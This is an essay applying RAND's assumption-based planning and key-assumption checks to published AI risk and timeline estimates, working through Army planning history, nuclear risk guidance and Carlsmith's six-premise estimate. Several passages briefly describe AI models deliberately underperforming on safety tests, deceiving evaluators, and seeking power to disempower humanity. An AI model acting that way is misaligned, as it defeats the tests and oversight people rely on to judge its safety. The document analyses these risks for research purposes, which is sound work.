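# Assumption-based planning and key-assumption registers for AI risk estimates

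## Assumption-based planning and the AI estimates it could be applied to

Assumption-based planning is a method for testing an existing plan. Users list the assumptions the plan depends on, work out which could fail, decide what would warn them of a failure, and prepare for it. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, began developing the method for the US Army in 1987 and later applied it to companies, universities and a large water district.

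The same idea might help with published estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, or of the date by which it will match human abilities. These estimates depend on assumptions, and people may go on quoting them after an assumption has failed. A key-assumption register would be a maintained list of the assumptions behind an estimate, with the evidence for each one, the warning signs that it is failing, the planned response if it fails and the person responsible for watching it. Such registers are not yet an established practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the tracking of model assumptions among the field's open questions.

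### A plan for dinner

James Dewar, a RAND mathematician who led the development of assumption-based planning, explains the method in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) with a plan for a romantic Friday dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan works only if both people are free on Friday, the patio has a table, the evening is warm and dry, and the car gets them there. Each of these is an assumption, meaning a statement that a plan or an estimate depends on and that its makers treat as true, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

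An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. In a plan for dinner with one particular person, that person's availability is load-bearing. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. The guest's availability is very vulnerable for a first date but fairly solid for a spouse's birthday. Dewar thinks the worst surprises come from assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

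Some assumptions never reach the list. The host may assume that the guest will love the restaurant's seafood menu. This is an implicit assumption, one the planner did not state, and it ruins the evening if the guest is allergic. Once the host notices it, they can simply ask about seafood when inviting the guest.

A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. A Friday morning forecast of rain that evening is a signpost for the assumption of good weather, and the host should respond by postponing or moving indoors. A shaping action is a step planners take now to make an assumption more likely to hold, such as phoning ahead to reserve the patio table, or less likely to hold if they want it to fail. A hedging action is a step they take now to be better prepared if an assumption fails.

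The car shows how shaping and hedging differ. If it has been acting up, taking it to the garage is a shaping action, because the repair makes the car more likely to run on Friday. Asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action, because it doesn't make your own car more likely to run but gets you to dinner if it fails. Dewar notes that planners usually find shaping actions easier to think of. Shaping actions are not always available, though. The host can't change the weather, and can only watch the forecast and have another plan ready.

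### From Army 21 to a general method

The method came out of a planning exercise called Army 21, in which the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command tried to work out how the Army should fight up to 30 years ahead. Its planners gathered data, projected trends forward, put together a most likely future world, and planned for that world. Ben-Horin and Schwarz (1988), in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, a critical review for RAND, proposed that the Army project its needs over 10 to 15 years from its current doctrine, and separately explore the period 30 to 40 years out by comparing several visions of the future. In the book's preface, Dewar recalls that he and his RAND colleague Morlie Levin had started on a different answer in 1987, and that the fall of the Berlin Wall two years later gave the Army a much wider reason to want a new way of planning.

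Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, the RAND report that first set out the method in full, put the objection to trends in terms of probability. Planning for the most likely world makes sense when that world has, say, an even chance or better of coming about. In very uncertain times the most likely world may have a probability far below one half, so a plan made for it will probably meet some other world. Their alternative was to begin with something planners can know, namely what their current plans already assume, and to ask how the future could upset it. The report gives five steps:

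1. Identify the important assumptions underlying the organisation's operations or plans.
2. Identify which of them are vulnerable within the planning horizon, the furthest date that the planners consider.
3. Define signposts for the vulnerable assumptions.
4. Define shaping actions.
5. Define hedging actions, by imagining a world in which an assumption has failed and working out what the organisation could do now to be ready for it.

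Steps 3, 4 and 5 need only the results of steps 1 and 2, so planners can take them in any order or all at once. Dewar and colleagues took a chapter to explain this because the numbering suggests that every step needs the one before. The exception is that planners may want to see a signpost before carrying out a hedging action that would badly disrupt current work, though they can define the action without one.

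Planners can also stop partway through assumption-based planning. In 1995 the Army asked RAND for the first two steps only, as a test of Force XXI, its concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed listed 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions, asked Army planners how important and how vulnerable each one was, and left the remaining steps to the Army. An AI forecaster who cannot act on a forecast could similarly publish its assumptions and their weak points for others to act on.

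The 1993 report used "important" for what Dewar's 2002 book calls a "load-bearing" assumption, and the earlier term needed some explaining. One assumption behind the Army's future concept was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal of energy and money preparing for this, but the assumption was not important in the method's sense because the Army's operations would not change if it had to fight alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the concept would be seriously undermined without it. "Load-bearing" is the better term for AI estimates too, since many important matters have no effect on the number.

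### A test for plans that already exist

Dewar calls the method a "post-planning" tool. It produces signposts and a set of actions to take now, but these are not a complete plan because they leave out what the organisation should do if every assumption holds. The omission is deliberate. Dewar (2002) argues in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, the book's last chapter, that a world in which every assumption holds is more likely to distract planners than to help them think about uncertainty. For the same reason, he does not recommend the method for planning from scratch.

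The method also doesn't predict anything. In step 2, planners identify events that could plausibly happen before the horizon, without having to say which of them will. It is hard to establish how well the method works in practice, and the 1993 report acknowledges that nothing done in the short term can prove the worth of a planning method.

Dewar and colleagues got poor results when they tried the method on an early stage of the Army's equipment modernisation plan, a ranked list of everything the Army might want if cost were no object. The assumptions they extracted were very general, because the list allowed reasonably well for almost anything that could happen. They concluded that a plan's important assumptions do not become clear until somebody has made the difficult choices. Dewar and colleagues judged the plan ready for the method once the Army had imposed a budget on the list and the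 overseeing agencies had adjusted it. An AI estimate seems similar to the first version of that list, because publishing it does not require anyone to give anything up.

### Four kinds of AI estimate

Survey and panel probabilities summarise experts' answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, figures repeated in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Panels question the same experts over several rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds.

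To estimate an outcome's probability as a product of premises, an analyst breaks the outcome into a chain of premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. Five premises at 70% each give about 17%, and halving any one probability halves the result.

Scenario-based risk models map how a hazard, such as an AI system that can help with cyberattacks, could lead to harm, and then estimate how likely and how severe that harm is. Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, whose analysts broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events and combined their probabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls on developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define the term.

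Timeline models forecast when AI will reach a stated capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these models for RAND. Language models did most of the drafting, and the human authors checked it. The most influential model it describes is Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, which projects when developers will have enough computing power to match an anchor such as the estimated capacity of the human brain.

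### What an estimate rests on

RAND's definition of an assumption does not quite fit these estimates. The 1993 report defines an assumption as an assertion about "some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. Dewar's chapter *A taxonomy of assumptions* changes "assertion" to "judgment or evaluation" but still refers to the future. The Force XXI study uses a slightly broader definition that also covers the world as it is today.

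Some of the assumptions behind AI estimates suit assumption-based planning, and are of a kind that an Army planner in 1993 could easily have listed. Sarma and colleagues, for example, state that their analysis largely assumes that current investment, scaling and improvement will continue, though at varying rates. They also name things that could end this trend, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and regulation.

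Definitions fit assumption-based planning much less well. The 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Since both answers come from the same survey, the 69-year gap is mainly or entirely due to how the questions were framed, rather than to disagreement about the future. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the date for "human-level AI" assumes that the first question is the right one, and no future event could show that assumption to be false.

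The conditions a question sets matter as much. In the panel study, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual, but only five when they assumed pragmatic mitigations. The choice of respondents matters too. The audience at a public event at Harvard, answering a question adapted from the 2023 survey, gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The event's organisers think the gap likely reflects a self-selected audience, an extra parenthesis in the question, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress. With so many differences at once, it would be rash to attribute most of the gap to any one of them.

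A model's structure also contains assumptions. Classical risk assessment for reactors assumes that analysts can specify in advance how a system may fail, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for AI systems that operate in open-ended environments. Some cybersecurity models treat factors as independent or only weakly related, although the late stages of an attack cannot succeed unless the early ones have. These structural assumptions can change the estimate considerably, and they are easy to miss because they are not among the model's inputs.

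Finally, an estimate depends on how its makers read the evidence. Cotra's 2020 report put the median around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who later applied newer data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency got central dates around 2030, about twenty years earlier, because both trends had run faster than the original model assumed. But the same review finds that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

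A register for AI estimates therefore needs the wider definition given with the dinner example, in which an assumption is any statement that the estimate depends on. This includes definitions, question wording, model structure and interpretations of past data, as well as claims about the future.

### The decisions behind the number

The harder problem is that an estimate is not a plan, even under a wider definition. RAND calls an assumption load-bearing if its failure would change what the organisation does, but a probability on its own does not specify any action. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed met a similar problem with Force XXI, a concept in which many decisions were still open. They held that planners reveal their assumptions only when they decide on actions. Suppose a planner writes that Russia could become a superpower again. Doing nothing about it would reveal a different belief about how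 likely that is than paying every year for heavy forces and a presence in Europe, even though the written sentence is the same.

They also showed that an action can change how much an assumption matters. The Force XXI documents assumed that operations other than war, such as peacekeeping, would need large numbers of soldiers. If the Army took no action, it would also be assuming that it had enough soldiers, and that second assumption would be load-bearing. If it redesigned its forces to handle both war and other operations, the original assumption would hardly matter.

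AI forecasts raise the same difficulty. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still make different choices, since a government official and a venture capitalist, for example, may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. They add that a decision-maker who knows some event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

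For example, a regulator might read a timeline model with a median of 2040 and schedule new security rules for 2035. The model assumes a certain rate of algorithmic progress. If progress is faster and the median moves to 2032, the rules arrive too late, so the assumption is load-bearing for the regulator. If progress is slower and the median moves to 2055, the rules arrive early, which has drawbacks but is probably tolerable. An AI developer that has already decided to protect its models against theft this year would do so in either case, so the assumption is not load-bearing for that decision, even though it affects the model's output just as much. A register that lists only the number and its inputs does not show this difference. It also needs to list the decisions that rely on the number, and preferably the people who will make them.

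## Finding the assumptions in a plan or an estimate

Planners seldom write down everything their plan depends on, so the first step of assumption-based planning is mostly close reading. Someone goes through the plan and asks what the planners must have believed about the world to make the choices they made. An analyst can read an AI risk estimate the same way, though the choices to look for are different.

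### Reading for choices

Dewar and colleagues suggest starting from a plan for the future rather than from the organisation's current operations. Those operations tend to mix old plans with ad hoc adjustments, which makes their assumptions harder to find. Recent events may also have already overturned one of those assumptions, and people then struggle to think about the old set at all.

In a well-made plan, it is fairly easy to see how the planners' view of the world led to their intended actions. If the connection is unclear, the 1993 report advises looking for statements of what the organisation will or must do and asking what each one implies about the world. Statements that express a choice are the most useful. "We will stress offensive operations" is a choice, because an army could stress defence, so we can ask what the planners expect of future wars that would favour attack. "We will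 produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals very little about the planners' assumptions, because any army would want good soldiers. It would be a choice only if the planners were giving up a large number of mediocre soldiers to get a few excellent ones.

A similar test works on AI forecasts. If a forecaster writes that a model counts the computing power used to train AI systems but ignores the computing power used to run them, a reader can ask what would have to be true of AI progress for that choice to be right. A reader learns almost nothing from a statement that the model uses the best available data.

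Statements that look like facts need the same treatment. Dewar and colleagues call "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" a judgment because it comes from indirect measurement. They deliberately left validity out of their definition of an assumption, so a planner can't keep a statement off the list by insisting that it is true. Much of the evidence about AI capabilities is also indirect. "The model cannot plan a cyberattack" usually means that testers tried to make it plan one and failed.

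Besides reading the written plan, Dewar and colleagues recommend talking to the people who developed it, reading their speeches, articles and testimony, looking at earlier studies, and listening to what people say in meetings. This matters most for implicit assumptions, which no sentence states, so the analyst has to argue from the weight of evidence. To show that the Army's concept assumed effective American long-range weapons, the analyst has to go through the documents and note where the concept relies on the weapons, how it would suffer without them, and that it contains no discussion of what to do if they fail. That omission is easy to overlook and seems obvious only once someone has pointed it out.

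Marshall (2011), in *The Joker Is Wild*, lists other places to find implicit assumptions in military plans: the commander's statement of intent, the points where the commander expects to make a decision, the key tasks, and the description of the operating environment. Marshall, a retired brigadier general, gives the example of evacuating American citizens from a foreign country. The intent may be to get every citizen out safely, and one task may be to collect people at certain points. The planners have then assumed that people can reach those points. If they can't, it is unclear whether the commander wants troops to fetch them. The planners may also be relying on hired aircraft, which might not be available if the country turns hostile.

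### Explicit and implicit assumptions

RAND divides explicit assumptions into two classes by how they got into the plan, and implicit assumptions into two classes by how they were left out of the text. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Class | How it arises | Army example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, directed | Someone with authority tells the planners to assume it | NATO will still exist in 15 years | A government client tells forecasters to assume no new regulation |
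| Explicit, elected | The planners choose it and state it | No major nuclear exchange will happen in the planning period | Forecasters state that they assume no war between major powers |
| Implicit, unrecognised | The planners do not notice it | The United States will have at least parity in long-range weapons | Everyone on an expert panel takes "AI" to mean language models |
| Implicit, suppressed | The planners leave it out | There will still be a separate Army in 15 years | A developer does not mention that its risk estimate depends on its security holding against a foreign government |

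Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether planners should publish suppressed assumptions, but they recommend reviewing them from time to time, in private if necessary. An outside reader of an AI estimate usually can't tell whether an assumption is unrecognised or suppressed. The reader can find out by writing to the authors, who will probably be happy to add an assumption they missed and less happy to add one they left out on purpose.

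An explicit assumption can also become implicit over time. Dewar describes organisations that carry out a plan successfully, forget the assumptions that made it work, and end up with habits that nobody thinks to question. Planning can create new assumptions too. In his example, a company responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. This stretches its finances, so it now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years, which did not matter before the plan.

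Some of these assumptions are obvious to an outsider. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans appeared to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised, then agreed that the company should think through a couple of downturns. The market fell before the company had finished. Dewar says that a typical application of assumption-based planning finds one or two assumptions that are implicit, load-bearing and vulnerable.

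### The 23 assumptions of Army 21

The Army 21 work is the fullest example of the procedure. The Army's current doctrine was due for revision, so the RAND team chose the draft they expected to replace it, the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept. The draft was not ideal, because the Army was still evaluating it, but it was the most coherent document available. The team ignored anything published after September 1990. The development team at Fort Leavenworth had just finished its work, so the researchers could interview its members about what they had assumed.

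From the documents alone, the researchers extracted about two dozen assumptions, slightly more than half of them stated explicitly. After discussions with the authors, they agreed on a list of 23, with 15 explicit and 8 implicit. The researchers were mainly interested in assumptions about things the Army could not control. For example, the list included the assumptions that some enemies would have large numbers of high-quality weapons, that enemies would more likely come from less developed countries, and that opposing forces would unavoidably intermingle on the battlefield.

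Not all 23 assumptions were load-bearing. The 1993 report lists nine as a sample and says that arguably only the implicit ones among them are load-bearing. The sample is small and comes from one plan, but the finding makes sense because planners are more likely to have prepared for the failure of an assumption they have written down. About a third of the assumptions were implicit, similar to the 21 out of 72 in the Force XXI study.

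The report's main example of an important implicit assumption concerns long-range weapons, but RAND's publications word it in several ways. The list of 23 includes both that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective and that the United States would have at least rough parity in them. Dewar's book says the implicit assumption was that the United States would maintain its lead, and that finding it led the Army to address the matter explicitly in its doctrine. (The book dates the discovery to 1987, which is hard to reconcile with a document from 1990.) These assumptions differ, because the United States could keep its lead and still have ineffective weapons if enemies found a way to hide from them. An assumption on a register needs wording precise enough to show whether losing the lead, parity or effectiveness would count as a failure.

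### How long the list should be

The search can turn up far too many assumptions, since any plan depends on the laws of physics, the positions of the continents and the sun rising tomorrow. Dewar and colleagues give no firm limit, though they say that 2,000 important assumptions is clearly too many. They suggest shortening the list by counting an assumption as important only if its failure would require a bigger change in the organisation's plans. But they advise against cutting the list early, because the next step, checking which assumptions could fail within the planning horizon, removes many anyway. They especially want to keep judgments that the organisation has come to treat as facts, because they expect these to cause the most serious disruption.

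In assumption-based planning, planners are responsible for finding everything that could threaten the plan, and leaders for deciding what to do about it, so planners should not drop an important assumption without the leaders' agreement. People will disagree about which assumptions are important, and internal politics will influence which ones are kept. The 1993 report treats this influence as unavoidable and sometimes useful. In the 1920s, for example, the Army bureaucracy restricted the study of tank warfare, which survived only because some officers were politically skilful. For AI estimates there is often no leadership to consult, because the people who write, quote and act on an estimate may work for different organisations. An author who drops an assumption is then making that decision for readers they have never met.

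The opposite problem is that nobody can know when the list is complete. Dewar and colleagues expect it to grow over repeated planning cycles, because an important assumption stays on the list until events overtake it. In his book, Dewar suggests speeding this up by showing the list to outsiders with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." He reports that people with a fresh perspective then add things that seem obvious to them, and that some of the most critical implicit assumptions come to light this way. The wording probably helps because it invites readers to correct a list that the planners admit is incomplete. AI forecasters could do this with little effort by publishing the list next to the estimate and asking for additions.

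### The Key Assumptions Check

American intelligence analysts have a similar procedure called the Key Assumptions Check. It is one of a set of structured analytic techniques, in which analysts write out reasoning they would otherwise do in their heads. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of these techniques, presents them as a way to deal with incomplete and ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind.

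*Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, defines a key assumption as any hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and that forms the basis of an assessment. The analysts first write their current judgment where everyone can see it. They then list all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for the judgment to be valid, and challenge them one by one. The summary recommends doing this at the start of a project, before finalising a judgment, when rechecking an old one, and when a group has worked on an issue for so long that it may have developed a fixed view.

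The check is in one respect closer to what an AI estimate needs, because it starts from a judgment and does not require a plan. An analyst could write "there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050" at the top of a page and list what must be true for that to hold. But "must be true" suits a yes-or-no judgment better than a probability, because if one premise fails, the estimate might move to 8% or 30%. For a probability, it is more useful to ask how far the number would move if a premise failed.

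### Assumptions behind AI safety tests

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) was an early proposal for AI developers to publish their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper is about evaluations, the tests developers run to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Developers work out how a model could cause harm, design tasks as proxies for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model fails these tasks, they tend to conclude that it is safe to release.

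This conclusion depends on at least three assumptions: that developers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three for human misuse, because the testers only need to match what a malicious person could find or do. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, which might notice a route to harm that no human had considered or deliberately underperform on the test.

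Forecasting the danger of future models requires more. The usual approach is to test for precursor capabilities, meaning skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when a model shows them. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this:

1. The developer has considered every relevant way the next models could cause harm.
2. The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
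3. A model cannot gain the dangerous capabilities without the precursors.
4. The testers have fully drawn out the precursor capabilities.
5. The gap in computing power between the precursors and the dangerous capabilities is large enough for a test to catch the precursors first.
6. The developer is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data, architecture and training methods as well as computing power.
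7. The developer can forecast accurately from the test results.

They consider the sixth feasible if the developers who understand these factors must report on them honestly. They say that nobody can currently justify the third or the fifth rigorously. For the seventh, they note that forecasters had no track record in 2024 and that too few generations of models may remain to build one before models become dangerous.

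They propose that regulators should require developers to publish such a list with a justification for each item, and have third-party experts review it. They would halt development of high-risk systems unless reviewers judged the assumptions very likely to hold. This is much stricter than assumption-based planning, where planners expect some assumptions to be weak and prepare for that. It also gives developers a reason to describe their assumptions vaguely or leave some out, because an honest list could halt their work if several assumptions cannot be justified today. The external review is supposed to catch this, but reviewers would need to know the tests nearly as well as the developer does. A register without penalties would avoid this incentive but be easier to ignore.

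### Assumptions in governance proposals and company frameworks

In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the assumptions in five American proposals for governing advanced AI. They note that their approach resembles assumption-based planning. The proposals were OpenAI's 2023 account of its own approach, a plan from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups, an academic paper with 24 authors, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, and a framework by four US senators.

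For each proposal, they recorded why AI should be governed, what would be governed, who would do it, and how. They then looked for assumptions in the way these parts fit together. For example, a proposal that gives auditors the job of inspecting models relies on the assumption that capable auditors exist and will have access. This method uses the same principle as RAND's reading of "will" statements, but is more systematic because it compares every actor with the tools that actor would have to use.

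Four of the five proposals depend on a working system of third-party auditors, four on the government having enough technical talent, and four on developers being able to turn general guidance into practice. The report cites research showing that auditing has serious problems, including poorly scoped standards and auditors who are not independent, so this one weak assumption threatens most of the proposals. All five assume that disclosures from AI companies are useful, and that risk management standards and information sharing are necessary. There was much less agreement about which techniques work. Most assumptions about techniques, such as watermarking AI output or monitoring who uses computing power, appear in only two or three proposals.

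These counts need care because an assumption counted as shared if it appeared in as few as two proposals, and a proposal may lack an assumption because it did not cover the subject, not because its writers disagreed. The method would still be useful for AI estimates. If several timeline models all assume continued growth in computing power, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and comparing their lists of assumptions would reveal this.

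Company safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, are a third place to look. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company clearly outlines the assumptions essential for its assurance processes to work. Assurance processes are the measures that are supposed to show that a model won't cause harm even if it is capable of it.

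Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%. Its framework acknowledges that assurance depends on assumptions, for example about what a model is inclined to do, but does not set them out for specific processes. Meta scored 25% for implicitly recognising that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic scored 10%, which on this scale means they barely acknowledge the matter. xAI, NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

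These scores are only a partial measure of how openly companies state their assumptions. The criterion covers only measures against loss of control, and the study looked only at the companies' frameworks, so a company might state its assumptions in a research paper and get no credit. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that the study assessed. Still, Barnett and Thiergart found assumptions hardest to justify for these measures, and the companies say very little about them. Multiplying the study's weights together gives the criterion 0.75% of a company's overall score, so a company could leave out every assumption with little effect on that score.

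### Five classes for AI estimates

RAND's classes describe whether and why planners stated an assumption. For policy proposals, the CSET report suggests grouping assumptions by whether they concern facts, the capacity of organisations, whether mechanisms work, or values. For an estimate, it seems more useful to sort assumptions by where they enter the calculation, because the reader then knows where to look for them. The five classes here are a working scheme, not an established one. Suppose a developer tests its current model and publishes a 1% probability that its next model will contribute to severe harm within a year of release.

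The first class of assumptions is definitions, which are usually in the wording of the question or in a glossary. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. A chemical attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would count for xAI but probably not for OpenAI, so a 1% risk estimate would mean different things at the two companies.

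Scope or condition assumptions concern what the estimate leaves out and what it takes as given. For example, the developer may have considered only people misusing the model, and not the model acting on its own. The 1% then covers only part of the risk, and readers who take it for the whole will be too optimistic. Readers can find such omissions in the list of exclusions, if there is one, or as gaps in the list of scenarios.

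Assumptions about model structure concern which steps the calculation has and how they connect. A developer that expects no danger until a precursor capability appears has assumed that the precursor is necessary. If that is wrong, changing the numbers in the model won't reveal it, because the model includes no other route to the danger. A reader has to find the mistake by looking at a diagram of the steps, or drawing one, and asking what is missing.

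Parameter values are easier to find, since they are the model's numerical inputs. One of them here is the gap in computing power between the precursor and the dangerous capability. Suppose the developer tests its models every time their training computing power quadruples. If the gap is fourfold or more, a test will always come in time to catch the precursor. If it is only twofold, a test will do so about half the time, assuming the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale. The developer's 1% could then be far too low even if the structure of its model is right.

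The last class of assumptions covers the step from an observation to a claim. The developer concludes that its current model lacks the ability because the model failed a proxy task. But the testers may have prompted it badly, the task may have been a poor substitute for the real one, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. These assumptions tend to appear in sentences that cite a test result, often in a single word such as "cannot" where the evidence supports only "did not".

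## Which assumptions the estimate rests on, and how likely they are to fail

A long list of assumptions isn't much use until someone identifies the ones that deserve attention by judging how load-bearing each one is (how much the estimate depends on it) and how vulnerable it is (how likely it is to fail). For a numerical estimate, an analyst can largely calculate how load-bearing an assumption is. Vulnerability is mostly a matter of judgment, though some simple arithmetic helps.

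### What counts as a reasonable alternative

RAND tests whether an assumption is load-bearing by supposing it is false and asking whether the plan would change significantly. The equivalent test for an estimate is to replace the assumption and recompute. The result depends on the replacement, and an extreme one can make almost any assumption look load-bearing, so the test needs a rule about which replacements are fair.

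Nuclear engineers have a rule for deciding which assumptions are key in probabilistic risk assessments of reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarification to Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 1*, from around 2007, quotes the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' definition of a "key assumption". An assumption is key if the field has no agreed approach to the question and the analysts know that a reasonable alternative would produce different results. A simplification made for convenience also counts if a more detailed model would give different results. "Different results" means a change in the plant's risk profile, such as the total frequency of core damage or the accident sequences that contribute most to it. A reasonable alternative needs "broad acceptance within the technical community" and a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace.

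The NRC staff thought this definition too subjective. Even a tiny change in the frequency of core damage could count as a different result, and analysts don't know in advance which decisions their model will support, so they might have to treat every assumption as key. The staff preferred that analysts building a model identify its assumptions and note which part of the model each one affects, then calculate the effects only when someone wants to use the model for a particular decision. The NRC's guidelines for changes to a plant's licence, for example, divide results into regions. An assumption is key to such a decision if it leaves analysts unsure which region the result falls in, or whether it is close to a boundary.

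The commission's current guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), keeps this approach and separates three sources of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of the inputs, which analysts represent with probability distributions. Model uncertainty arises where experts disagree about how to model something, and analysts usually deal with it by trying the alternatives. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. Analysts can often put an upper limit on a risk they know they have omitted, but for risks nobody has thought of, regulators have to rely on other protections such as safety margins.

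The guidance also lets analysts skip comparing a model with alternatives if it is a "consensus model", meaning it has a published basis, has passed peer review, is widely used and has the NRC's acceptance for the purpose.

AI risk estimates have nothing like a consensus model, and hardly any assumption about advanced AI has broad acceptance. A forecaster who read the nuclear definition strictly could claim that there are no reasonable alternatives to test, because experts disagree about all of them. A looser rule would probably work better, such as counting an alternative as reasonable if qualified people have published it with their reasons. The division of labour transfers more easily to AI. Forecasters could list their assumptions and what each one affects, and a regulator or company could then work out which ones are key to its own decision.

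### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is a good example to work through because he published all of its inputs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and that this would be an existential catastrophe (roughly, one that destroys most of the value of humanity's future). The estimate covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would let them do.

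Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" splits an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into a chain of six premises whose probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which he rounded to about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

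RAND's test doesn't distinguish between these premises. All six count as load-bearing, because the scenario needs every one of them and the product falls to zero if any is false. Changing the probabilities by the same proportion doesn't distinguish between them either. Doubling the third premise's probability from 40% to 80% doubles the result to 10.3%, but doubling the fifth's would do the same.

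The premises differ in how far their probabilities could reasonably move. The sixth can't double because it is already at 95%, and raising it to 100% increases the estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%. The ranges in the table below are invented. The last two columns show the estimate when one premise moves to one end of its range and the others stay at Carlsmith's values.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Invented range | Estimate at low end | Estimate at high end |
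|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 50–95% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65–95% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 10–80% | 1.3% | 10.3% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 45–85% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
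| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 20–70% | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80–99% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

With these ranges, varying the third premise changes the estimate most, and varying the fifth changes it second most. Because the estimate is a product, each input's effect depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of its plausible range. Other models behave differently. For instance, in a timeline model that extends an exponential trend, a small change in the growth rate compounds over the years.

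Suppose a government would start a large safety programme if the risk exceeded 10%. Only the third premise can raise the estimate above 10% by itself, so it is key to the decision in the NRC staff's sense. Setting the fifth to the high end of its range raises the estimate to only 9.0%, but the estimate exceeds 10% if the first, second or fourth is also at the high end. The staff allow for this by asking analysts to vary assumptions both individually and in logical combinations.

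The table also helps in interpreting Carlsmith's revision, because his note gives only the new total. If he had become certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, the product would have been 7.9%, or just under 10% after adding his two percentage points for other scenarios. He must therefore have changed his mind about something besides the arrival of powerful AI, but a reader can't tell what. A register could record which assumption changed each time the estimate did.

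### The assumptions behind a probability

"The probability of the third premise is 40%" makes a poor register entry, since it is hard to imagine an event that would show it to be false. The reasons Carlsmith gives for the figure are more useful. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems with AI systems before anyone puts them to use, unless the systems actively and successfully deceive people. He also expects regulation, liability and the fear of a public backlash to make developers less willing to use systems they are unsure about. For the fourth premise, he expects a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger, before any failure causes a trillion dollars of damage.

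These are claims about the world, and evidence could count against them. An analyst can ask how the probability of the third premise would change if testing missed most problems, then recalculate the estimate. If that probability rose to 60%, the estimate would rise to 7.7%. Choosing the new probability takes judgment, and two analysts may disagree about it, but their disagreement would at least be about something specific.

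### One at a time, together and in every order

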